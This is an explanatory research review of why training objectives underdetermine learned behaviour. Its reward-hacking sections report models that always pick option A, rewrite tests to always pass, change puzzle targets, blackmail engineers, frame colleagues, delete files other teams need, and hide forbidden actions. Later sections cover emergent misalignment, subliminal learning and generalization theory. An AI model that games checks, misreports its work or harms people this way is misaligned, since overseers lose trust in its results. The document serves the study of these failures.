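In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a similar situation for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into four-option questions and always put the correct answer at A. A model could earn the full reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model on the same questions with the options shuffled.

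On 135 new questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered about 67% correctly after the shuffled training. After the other training, it answered 26% correctly, which is about chance, and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models received the same reward but mostly continued to solve the problems.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that a model's size alone does not determine whether it learns the shortcut. Some models may have avoided it because they already solved nearly every problem, so their answers all got the same score and GRPO had little to reinforce. The training schedule may have encouraged the shortcut in others, because in the first stage the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out a calculation.

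Many of the affected models could still do the mathematics. The reward depended only on the format and the chosen option, so nothing in training required the option to match the model's reasoning. In 19% of test answers from Qwen2.5 3B, the reasoning reached the correct number but the model chose a wrong option, usually A. That figure comes from a program that looked for the correct number, while a language model judge put the share at 66%, so the exact rate is uncertain. After shuffled training, the share was 0% by the program's count and 6% by the judge's.

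The habit of choosing A also carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after shuffled training. The researchers then gave it a single choice between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action in 84% of samples when that action was option A, and never when it was option B. Someone who saw only the first version might have inferred that the model preferred to do harm.

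Training for another 200 steps with shuffled options removed the habit of choosing A in some models but not in others. In two of its three runs, Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

### The same loophole, used by some models

A reward can also reinforce cheating directly. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. It writes the solution in one file, and a test in a second file determines the reward. The model can edit both files, so it can change the target or make the test accept anything. The researchers checked separately whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

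Of eight models trained in this way, only two learned to cheat. The others became better at the puzzle, although cheating would have earned the same reward. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. These were all the solutions that had passed the test, including about 1.2% that were cheats. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, which had not cheated before, now cheated in more than 96% of cases in the final evaluation, but Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did.

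One likely reason a few examples can matter so much is that training can reinforce cheating only if the model sometimes tries it. The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5 7B learned to replace the test with one that always passed, while Qwen2.5 3B, which had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. Whether a model that cheats also wants the reward is a separate question.

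### From cheating to other misbehavior

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told models about ways to cheat, either in their prompts or through training on synthetic documents, and then trained them on programming tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed largely prevented this wider misbehavior, although the reward was the same.

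Outside researchers did not have access to Anthropic's models or training tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). When the prompt described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most runs. When the information about the cheats came only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

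Wider misbehavior was much less consistent. In one of the worst cases, a run of Olmo 7B trained on documents, the model misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across the tests. Most of this came from a test of whether it would frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time. In a second run with a different random seed, it did so 39% of the time.

Golechha and colleagues compared these models with controls trained in the same way on tasks where the cheats did not work. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its control. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because its control had also become slightly worse. In two of the four models, the documents increased misbehavior before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found. Rewarding cheating can therefore lead to wider misbehavior, but how much depends on the model and its earlier training.

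### Inoculation prompting

Asking for the bad behavior during training is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested it in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) on models fine-tuned to imitate flawed examples. In one experiment, every training answer was a program that gave the right output for the visible test and failed on other inputs. The researchers added an instruction requesting this kind of program to each training prompt, and removed it when they tested the model. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before any fine-tuning.

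The proposed explanation is that an instruction to cheat already makes a cheating answer more likely, so training does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction. If so, instructions that make the model misbehave more before training should work better. In four of five cases, the correlation between misbehavior before training and how well the instruction worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. Choosing instructions this way failed in the fifth case, where the model had not yet learned to follow instructions and none of them made it cheat.

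Inoculation can also affect which of two rules a model learns when both fit the data. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using only examples in which reviews that mentioned ambiance had high ratings and all others had low ones. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Instructing the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance prevented most of the accuracy loss that the misleading pattern otherwise caused.

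Part of the benefit may come from using any fixed prompt during training. A model can associate what it learns with that prompt, whatever the prompt says, and show less of it when the prompt is absent. Riché and Warncke (2026) attribute part of the effect to this, according to Africa and Holmes (2026) in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. But the prompt's content also matters. In Wichers and colleagues' programming experiment, unrelated instructions, such as one not to write code in C#, worked much worse than instructions to cheat. Small changes in wording can matter too. In a test of whether models agree with users' wrong answers, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made an instruction much less effective.

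The association with the prompt is also a weakness, because a user can bring the behavior back by typing the training instruction. Africa and Holmes tested this on models trained on harmful advice and other undesirable examples, using a version of inoculation that adds clean examples. Where the test was informative, the instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned. They then replaced the training instruction with a new token that users cannot type. For a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, this reduced the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the English instruction from 32% to 0.1%.

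Even this did not remove the behavior from the weights. Using the weights, the researchers found unusual prompts that brought back much of the behavior in a Gemma model and some of it in an OLMo model, though not in Qwen. The new token also did not prevent harassment or excessive agreement with users.

These tests used fine-tuning on fixed answers. Africa and Holmes report that later work by Wong and colleagues found only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning. In the UK reproduction of Anthropic's experiment, a prompt that asked for cheating was followed by the highest average rate of misbehavior, but Golechha and colleagues say the low rates and wide margins of error make it hard to draw conclusions. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in training some of its Claude models.

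### Cheating learned from honest answers

Training can also make a model more likely to cheat even when none of the training answers cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with several tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the wrong one. With a prompt that encouraged this kind of cheating, it cheated 28% of the time.

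The researchers kept only the honest answers, checked them by hand and fine-tuned the model on them. When they left the encouraging prompt out of the training data, the model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, but it cheated less when they kept the prompt in.

The final answers were honest, but half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one example, the model noticed that a test gave the wrong minimum of three numbers. It considered adding an exception, then wrote the correct program. Training rewarded the model for reproducing this reasoning along with the answer, but left out the prompt that had caused the reasoning. The model may therefore have learned to consider cheating by default. Inoculation instead adds a prompt that accounts for the bad behavior.

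The effect also depended on how much a model already cheated. The same training data made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, cheat less. All three models cheated more than they did after training with the encouraging prompt left in, so the effect also occurs in models trained on answers they did not write.

Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation more directly. They trained on selected answers instead of using reinforcement learning, and they do not think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today. But the result shows that checking every final answer is not enough to determine what training will reinforce. Fine-tuning can also pass on traits through text that shows no obvious sign of them.

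### Cheating rates in current models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows that current models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks when run as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, the rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and, according to Faisal, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

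These differences do not show which rewards the developers used, because the tracker measures finished models, which can also differ in their training text, fine-tuning examples, prompts and safety training. In *Countdown-Code*, models trained with the same reward ended with cheating rates close to 0% and close to 100%, so a low rate does not prove that a model's rewards had no loopholes. Even a developer with full access to the training process may be unable to find the cause of misbehavior. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the misbehavior it investigated after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, although it suspects that changes to its training tasks have since reduced one form of it.

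How often a trained model cheats also depends on the situation. Vaid (2026) tested six leading models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing another agent's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated, and most copied it even when the record showed that it had been rejected.

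## Language models fine-tuned on example text

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on a smaller set of texts, usually requests paired with answers. The loss is still the next-token loss, although developers commonly count only the tokens in the answers. Fine-tuning also changes how the model answers other requests, even though the loss does not depend on those answers. A model can acquire traits that a person reading the training text would not notice there.

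### Insecure code and wrong advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code. The dataset pairs 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contain security vulnerabilities, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After this training, GPT-4o misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions that a model trained this way expresses a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

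The effect depended on the requests as well as the code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not occur when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the data presented it as educational. The loss rewarded writing insecure code whether or not the data gave an educational reason, so that reason must have changed what else the model learned.

To measure emergent misalignment, researchers usually ask a model open questions many times and have another model score the answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses 56 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, and counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. The measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning, and misaligned answers more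 than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. It gave the most misaligned answers to questions about safety and harm, but also gave some to questions about everyday relationships and the model's worldview.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extended the original experiment to wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and mathematics. All eight datasets made GPT-4o misbehave to a similar degree, and each had a stronger effect than insecure code. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

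Mixing in ordinary data can largely prevent the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two open models separately on each of three kinds of text, which were risky financial advice, encouragement of extreme sports and bad medical advice. Half of each training set was ordinary conversation. Only one of the six resulting models became significantly misaligned, in 18% (±8 percentage points) of its answers.

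### Outdated bird names

In later experiments, Betley and colleagues used harmless training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to respond with outdated 19th-century names when asked for a bird species. The model then behaved in many other ways as if it were living in that century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only between 1876 and 1889.

The size of the effect varies greatly between models. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites Betley and colleagues' finding that the effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

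*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that emergent misalignment occurs because narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion could explain why a model starts to give harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why a model fine-tuned on the bird names places itself in the 19th century, since safety training is not what normally prevents that. At least some of the changes that follow narrow fine-tuning must therefore have another cause.

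### Preferences passed on through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can acquire a preference from text that does not mention it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program removed every answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was. Students sometimes named the teacher's animal much more often than before fine-tuning.

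Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5 7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues show that the effect depends on how the student is trained. Both groups fine-tuned the open models with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. Their shared dimension, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

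The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The table shows how often, at rank 32, students of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9%.

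| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A student model trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in almost every answer under that prompt and almost never under the Qwen prompt. Nief and colleagues traced the effect to the prompt's tokens. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the preference, while applying it everywhere except that word removed most of the preference.

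Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA and an unreliable way to transmit behavior. Their experiments support this for animal preferences in small open models. They could not test this on the OpenAI models, where the effect was most reliable, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers.

### Why shared starting weights matter

The numbers do not refer to wolves, so the preference has to pass through the weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about how this can happen when the teacher and student models start from the same weights.

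Suppose a teacher network and a student network each have two weights, *a* and *b*, which start at zero. Each network's output on number tasks is *a* + *b*, and its preference for wolves is *b*. Training the teacher to prefer wolves raises its *b* to 1, so its number output also becomes 1. The student is then trained only to match that output. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights to 0.5, so it acquires half of the teacher's preference. If the student instead starts at (2, 0), its number output is 2, and the same training lowers both weights by 0.5, so its preference for wolves falls to −0.5.

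The general argument has the same form. Let δ be the change from the shared starting weights to the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the table of how strongly each output on the training inputs responds to each weight. For a small δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*δ. If the student lowers the squared difference by gradient descent with learning rate η, its first step is η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The component of this step along δ is proportional to

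δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η‖*J*δ‖²,

which is never negative. The step therefore cannot lead away from the teacher, and it leads partly toward the teacher whenever the teacher's change has any effect on the training outputs, whatever the outputs are about.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this covers only the first step, near the shared starting point. A teacher that has moved further from that point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change over many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence from small networks that classify handwritten digits. The student trains only on extra teacher outputs that play no role in recognizing digits, yet it still acquires the teacher's ability to classify them. The paper's explanation is that the gradient for matching the teacher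 stays aligned with the gradient for classifying digits as training continues.

The theorem does not strictly apply to the experiment with wolves, because that teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions. In earlier, more directly relevant work that Nief and colleagues cite, Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference passes through the few digits on which the teacher's and the student's predictions differ. Leaving those digits out of the loss eliminated the effect.

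### Which alignment texts carry over

Developers cannot write an example for every situation, so they also want fine-tuning to affect behavior in situations the examples don't cover. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of text for this purpose in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its assigned goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

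They first fine-tuned this model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the answers always avoided the unethical option. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers with an added instruction, for example to respect rules and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. These answers also avoided the unethical option but more often explained the ethical reasons for doing so. In a third dataset, users rather than the model faced the dilemmas and asked for advice, and the answers followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

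| Added training text | Tokens | Misbehavior in the dilemma tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Misbehavior depended on the quality of the advice. It rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

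A separate automated audit covered a broader range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehavior in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. These two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

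Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. These rates are not comparable with the figures in the table, which average three tests. In a smaller model, the documents together with further fine-tuning improved every measure in a reduced version of the audit, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. The separate results for stories come from the dilemma tests, so it is less clear how much the stories alone improve behavior elsewhere.

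A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. In these experiments, the models that recalled it better also blackmailed less often. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did this.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned recent misbehavior by Claude and other AI systems, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had also found poor generalization with the most obvious kind of training data, and they warned that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety in other situations. Their results show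 that training on some texts generalizes much better than training on others, but not that developers can reliably predict which ones will.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, propose the persona selection model to explain many of these results. To predict text by many different people and fictional characters, a language model has to learn how they behave. Marks and colleagues call these learned characters personas. On their account, later training mainly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

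The account predicts that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Its strictest version treats each example as evidence about the Assistant's character and updates by Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model starts with a 98% probability that the Assistant is competent and honest and a 2% probability that it is malicious. An honest programmer inserts a vulnerability 1% of the time, and a malicious programmer does so 50% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability of malice rises from 2% to about 51%, and after two it rises to 98%. If the request is for insecure code for a class, both characters would provide it, so the probability stays at 2%.

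This explains why an educational reason prevents emergent misalignment, and why inoculation prompting can work. It also fits the result with bird names, because someone who uses outdated names probably lives in the past. Kutasov and colleagues' results fit too, since an answer that gives ethical reasons for an action reveals more about a character than the action alone. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a research sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

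The account further predicts that training a model to deny that it has a system prompt, rather than decline to reveal it, will make the model more willing to lie in general. It also predicts that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text will make the finished assistant behave better. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found this effect, and the opposite effect for descriptions of badly behaved systems.

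Evidence from inside the networks also supports the account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in misaligned models. Marks and colleagues note that artificially strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how much the model misbehaved, and that it also occurs when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such patterns form early in pretraining and can still be used to steer the finished model.

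### Results that personas do not easily explain

Subliminal learning is hard to explain with the persona selection model. A list of numbers contains no obvious sign that its writer loves wolves, and the theorem about shared weights does not involve characters. The persona selection model may therefore describe what fine-tuning does when the text has a recognizable author, while other effects of training on the weights need a different explanation.

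Marks and colleagues discuss other behavior unlike a human character's. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Strings of near-gibberish can make models comply with harmful requests, although no plausible character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is still trying to portray the Assistant in these cases, but badly. That may be so, but it makes the account harder to test, because any inhuman behavior could count as a faulty portrayal.

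In one test prompt, a user promises to flip a coin and then request either a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers or one that it strongly dislikes. The model had to continue the user's message, not the Assistant's. It gave the preferred outcome a probability of 88% and the other 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently favored the preferred task, while the same model before post-training usually gave each outcome about 50%. If only the Assistant had preferences, the model should have predicted a fair coin flip. The Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

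Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all goal-directed behavior. They describe a hypothetical model trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a character who lies, but it could also switch from the Assistant to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case neither character would be lying, but the system as a whole would still conceal its knowledge of the Olympics, which someone studying only the characters would miss.

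They also expect that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no persona, since networks that start from random weights can learn to pursue goals without any human examples. They did not find that the account became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded such training, but they consider it plausible that it will.

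## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all eight cases, the training objective did not fully determine what the network learned. For systems trained with rewards, "exact minimizer" in the table means a policy with the highest possible training reward.

| Case | What training rewards | Exact minimizer | What networks learned | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders | Returning the input image | Any function that leaves every training image unchanged | The identity, a constant, or stored images that act as attractors | Depth, architecture, amount of data |
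| Image generators | Recovering clean images from noisy ones | A weighted average of training images, which generates only copies | New images at first, copies after long training | Training time, size of the training set and the network |
| Language models | Predicting the next token | Recitation of the training documents in their recorded proportions | General patterns of language, plus some passages word for word | Repetition, storage capacity relative to the data |
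| Small arithmetic networks | Right answers to the training examples | Any function with those answers, such as a table or the rule | Often a table first and the rule later | Share of cases in training, weight decay, network size |
| Models of recorded behavior | Predicting the next recorded action or position | The recorded proportions of what followed each history | Shortcuts, replayed demonstrations, majority moves | What the inputs reveal, amount of data |
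| Game and maze agents | Reaching the coin or the cheese | Any policy that does so as fast as possible on every training level | Skilled pursuit of a substitute, such as the right-hand end | Number of levels, and whether they separate the possible goals |
| Language models trained with rewards | Answers that pass an automatic check | Any policy whose answers always pass, honestly or not | Real solutions, a habit of choosing A, or cheating | What the model already tended to do |
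| Language models fine-tuned on example text | Predicting the example answers | Recitation of those answers, with other requests left open | The answers, plus traits that appear elsewhere | Reasons and context in the examples, starting weights |

### Shortfalls and ties

An image generator or language model that minimized its training loss exactly would only copy its training data. Real models don't reach that minimum, but longer training or a larger network tends to bring them closer to it and so increases copying. In modular arithmetic and in CoinRun, the main solutions have the same training loss, so something else determines which one the network learns.

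In other cases, the competing solutions have close but unequal training losses. The copycat driver's loss is slightly above the lowest, and "go right" scores slightly worse than "get the coin" once a few training levels have the coin elsewhere. Arithmetic networks trained with weight decay and some wrong answers in the data even learned the rule when memorizing a table of answers would have given a lower loss.

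### The bias toward smooth functions

One general account of what decides the outcome is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions first. Almost any function is a sum of waves, from slow ones that change gradually to fast ones that fluctuate over short distances. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) showed that deep networks learn the slow waves sooner. Suppose training halves the error in a slow wave every 10 steps and the error in a fast wave every 1,000. After 100 steps, about 0.1% of the slow wave's error remains, compared with 93% of the fast wave's. If the slow wave is the real pattern and the fast one is noise, a network whose training stops at this point has learned the pattern and very little of the noise.

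*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) compares spectral bias to a penalty on rough functions, although the loss contains no such penalty. The bias helps only if the pattern is smooth. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) calls the bias a partial explanation of why networks generalize well on natural data, and notes that they struggle with patterns that change rapidly. The bias also depends on the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. It is stronger with smooth functions such as tanh than with the common ReLU, which has a sharp bend at zero.

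This account fits image generators best, and Bonnaire and colleagues used the same idea to explain why copying starts late. It explains much less about modular arithmetic, where the numbers enter as unrelated symbols, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90 when training begins. In CoinRun, neither goal is obviously smoother. Autoencoders are a partial counterexample, because convolutional networks of up to five layers learned the identity function even though a constant function is smoother.

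### How much of weight space a solution fills

Another account is that training tends to find functions that many weight settings produce. Suppose a network has ten weights, each either 0 or 1, and only two functions fit the training data. The first function requires particular values for two of the weights, so 256 settings produce it. The second requires particular values for all ten, so only one setting produces it. A random choice among these 257 settings would give the first function with probability 256/257.

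*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that gradient-based training finds particular functions about as often as such random picks would. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this on handwritten digits. They trained a network a million times on the same 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd, and recorded its answers to 100 test images. Of about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, a few dozen accounted for 90% of the runs.

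Mingard and colleagues then estimated the results of choosing at random among the weights that fit the training data. The same few sets of answers dominated, and the average test error was 1.61%, compared with 1.88% after training. They conclude that most of the bias toward good solutions is in the architecture before training starts. Their estimate relies on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

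In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues made the comparison without this approximation. They repeatedly generated random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. With very few training examples, these networks classified new examples about as accurately as networks trained by gradient descent.

### Evidence against the volume account

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that match to poor starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from weights so large that the loss was already tiny once a network fitted its examples, so training almost stopped. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, trained networks reached a test accuracy of 83.6% and random ones 82.8%. With standard starting weights, trained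 networks reached 96.3%, while random ones did not improve. Wider networks did better than narrower ones only when trained by gradient descent.

These tests used at most a few dozen images, because random guessing becomes too slow with more. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) reached 600 images by using networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. Their program flipped a few weights at a time and favored combinations of training and test accuracy that it had rarely visited. They used the record of its visits to estimate how many of the networks that fit the training set have each test accuracy. The table shows the most common accuracy for their basic network on handwritten digits, next to the result of gradient descent.

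| Training images | Random choice among fitting networks | Gradient descent | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more, and gradient descent less, as the amount of data grows. The trend was not uniform, since for a deeper network the difference between random and trained versions rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. The trend also depends on whether the two methods are compared by the difference in points or by the ratio of their errors. In the table, random networks make 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On pictures of clothing, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the two methods became more alike by either measure.

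*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) presents two mathematical results about networks that reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements. As the network gets wider, randomly chosen weights that fit the measurements end up no better than weights chosen without looking at the data, although gradient descent is known to work well. As it gets deeper, randomly chosen weights that fit the measurements instead come to reconstruct the matrix perfectly, at least in networks without nonlinear units.

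*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favorable result for ReLU networks. Suppose a small network of width *w* and depth *d* can compute the true pattern, and the weights of a larger network of width *W* and depth *D* are picked at random from all those that fit *n* examples. The larger network's error is then at most about *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms, because one can extend the small network to the larger size in an enormous number of ways without changing what it computes. The results are compatible, since this guarantee also weakens as *W* grows while *n* stays the same.

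In modular arithmetic, a network can generalize better even as the volume of the low-loss region around its weights shrinks. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured how far they could move a trained network's weights in 500 random directions before the training loss passed a threshold, and computed a volume from these distances. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs of training on sums modulo 97, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, while the volume steadily shrank. A preference for large volumes can explain why the network memorizes first, but not why it later moves to a solution that generalizes. However, the measure covers only the region around one solution, and many small regions could together fill a large volume.

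Fan and colleagues' results for digits match the volume account better. A network trained on all 60,000 images also fits any 60 of them, and its test accuracy is about 98%. Networks trained on only 60 images reach about 68%, but their solutions fill far more of the region of weight space where networks fit those images. More data helps because it rules out these less accurate solutions. None of these experiments measured whether "go right" fills more weight space than "get the coin". The account also applies poorly to image generators, because it compares solutions that fit equally well, whereas only one function minimizes the denoising loss.

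### Weighing loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for cases where memorizing lowers the loss but requires a more complicated solution. The paper studies in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In one experiment, a transformer saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next color. Every training sequence came from one of a fixed number of urns. A model can memorize these urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the color proportions from the balls it has seen, which works for any urn.

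The transformers' predictions usually lay close to one of these two strategies or between them. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a gradual accumulation of evidence for the strategy with the lower loss, against an initial preference for the simpler one. After *N* training steps, the weight on memorizing is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γN¹⁻ᵅΔL − ln 2 · (mᵝ − gᵝ).

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's loss is than the general strategy's on the training urns, and *m* and *g* are the complexities of the two strategies, respectively. To estimate complexity, the researchers wrote each strategy as a program with its data and measured the size of the compressed file. They fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' behavior.

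Early in training, the complexity term is larger and the model generalizes. If training continues, the loss term overtakes it and the model switches to memorizing. With more urns, the memorizing program gets longer and the switch comes later. If α is 0.5 and ΔL stays the same, doubling the complexity term quadruples the training time before the switch. The researchers confirmed that the delay grows faster than the number of urns.

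The formula also worked for linear regression and a classification task, and for networks of different widths. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97 for the urns, and the formula explained 97% of the variation for regression. Wider networks had a smaller fitted complexity penalty, so they memorized more readily.

The same order occurs in image generators, where more training images also delay the switch. The formula might also explain the copycat driver, since a policy that attends to the traffic light is more complicated and lowers the loss only slightly. But it does not predict grokking. In modular arithmetic, both solutions fit the training sums, so ΔL is close to zero and the network should learn the simpler rule from the start. The formula can account for which solution these networks end up with, including in ungrokking, but not for the long period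 of memorization before they generalize.

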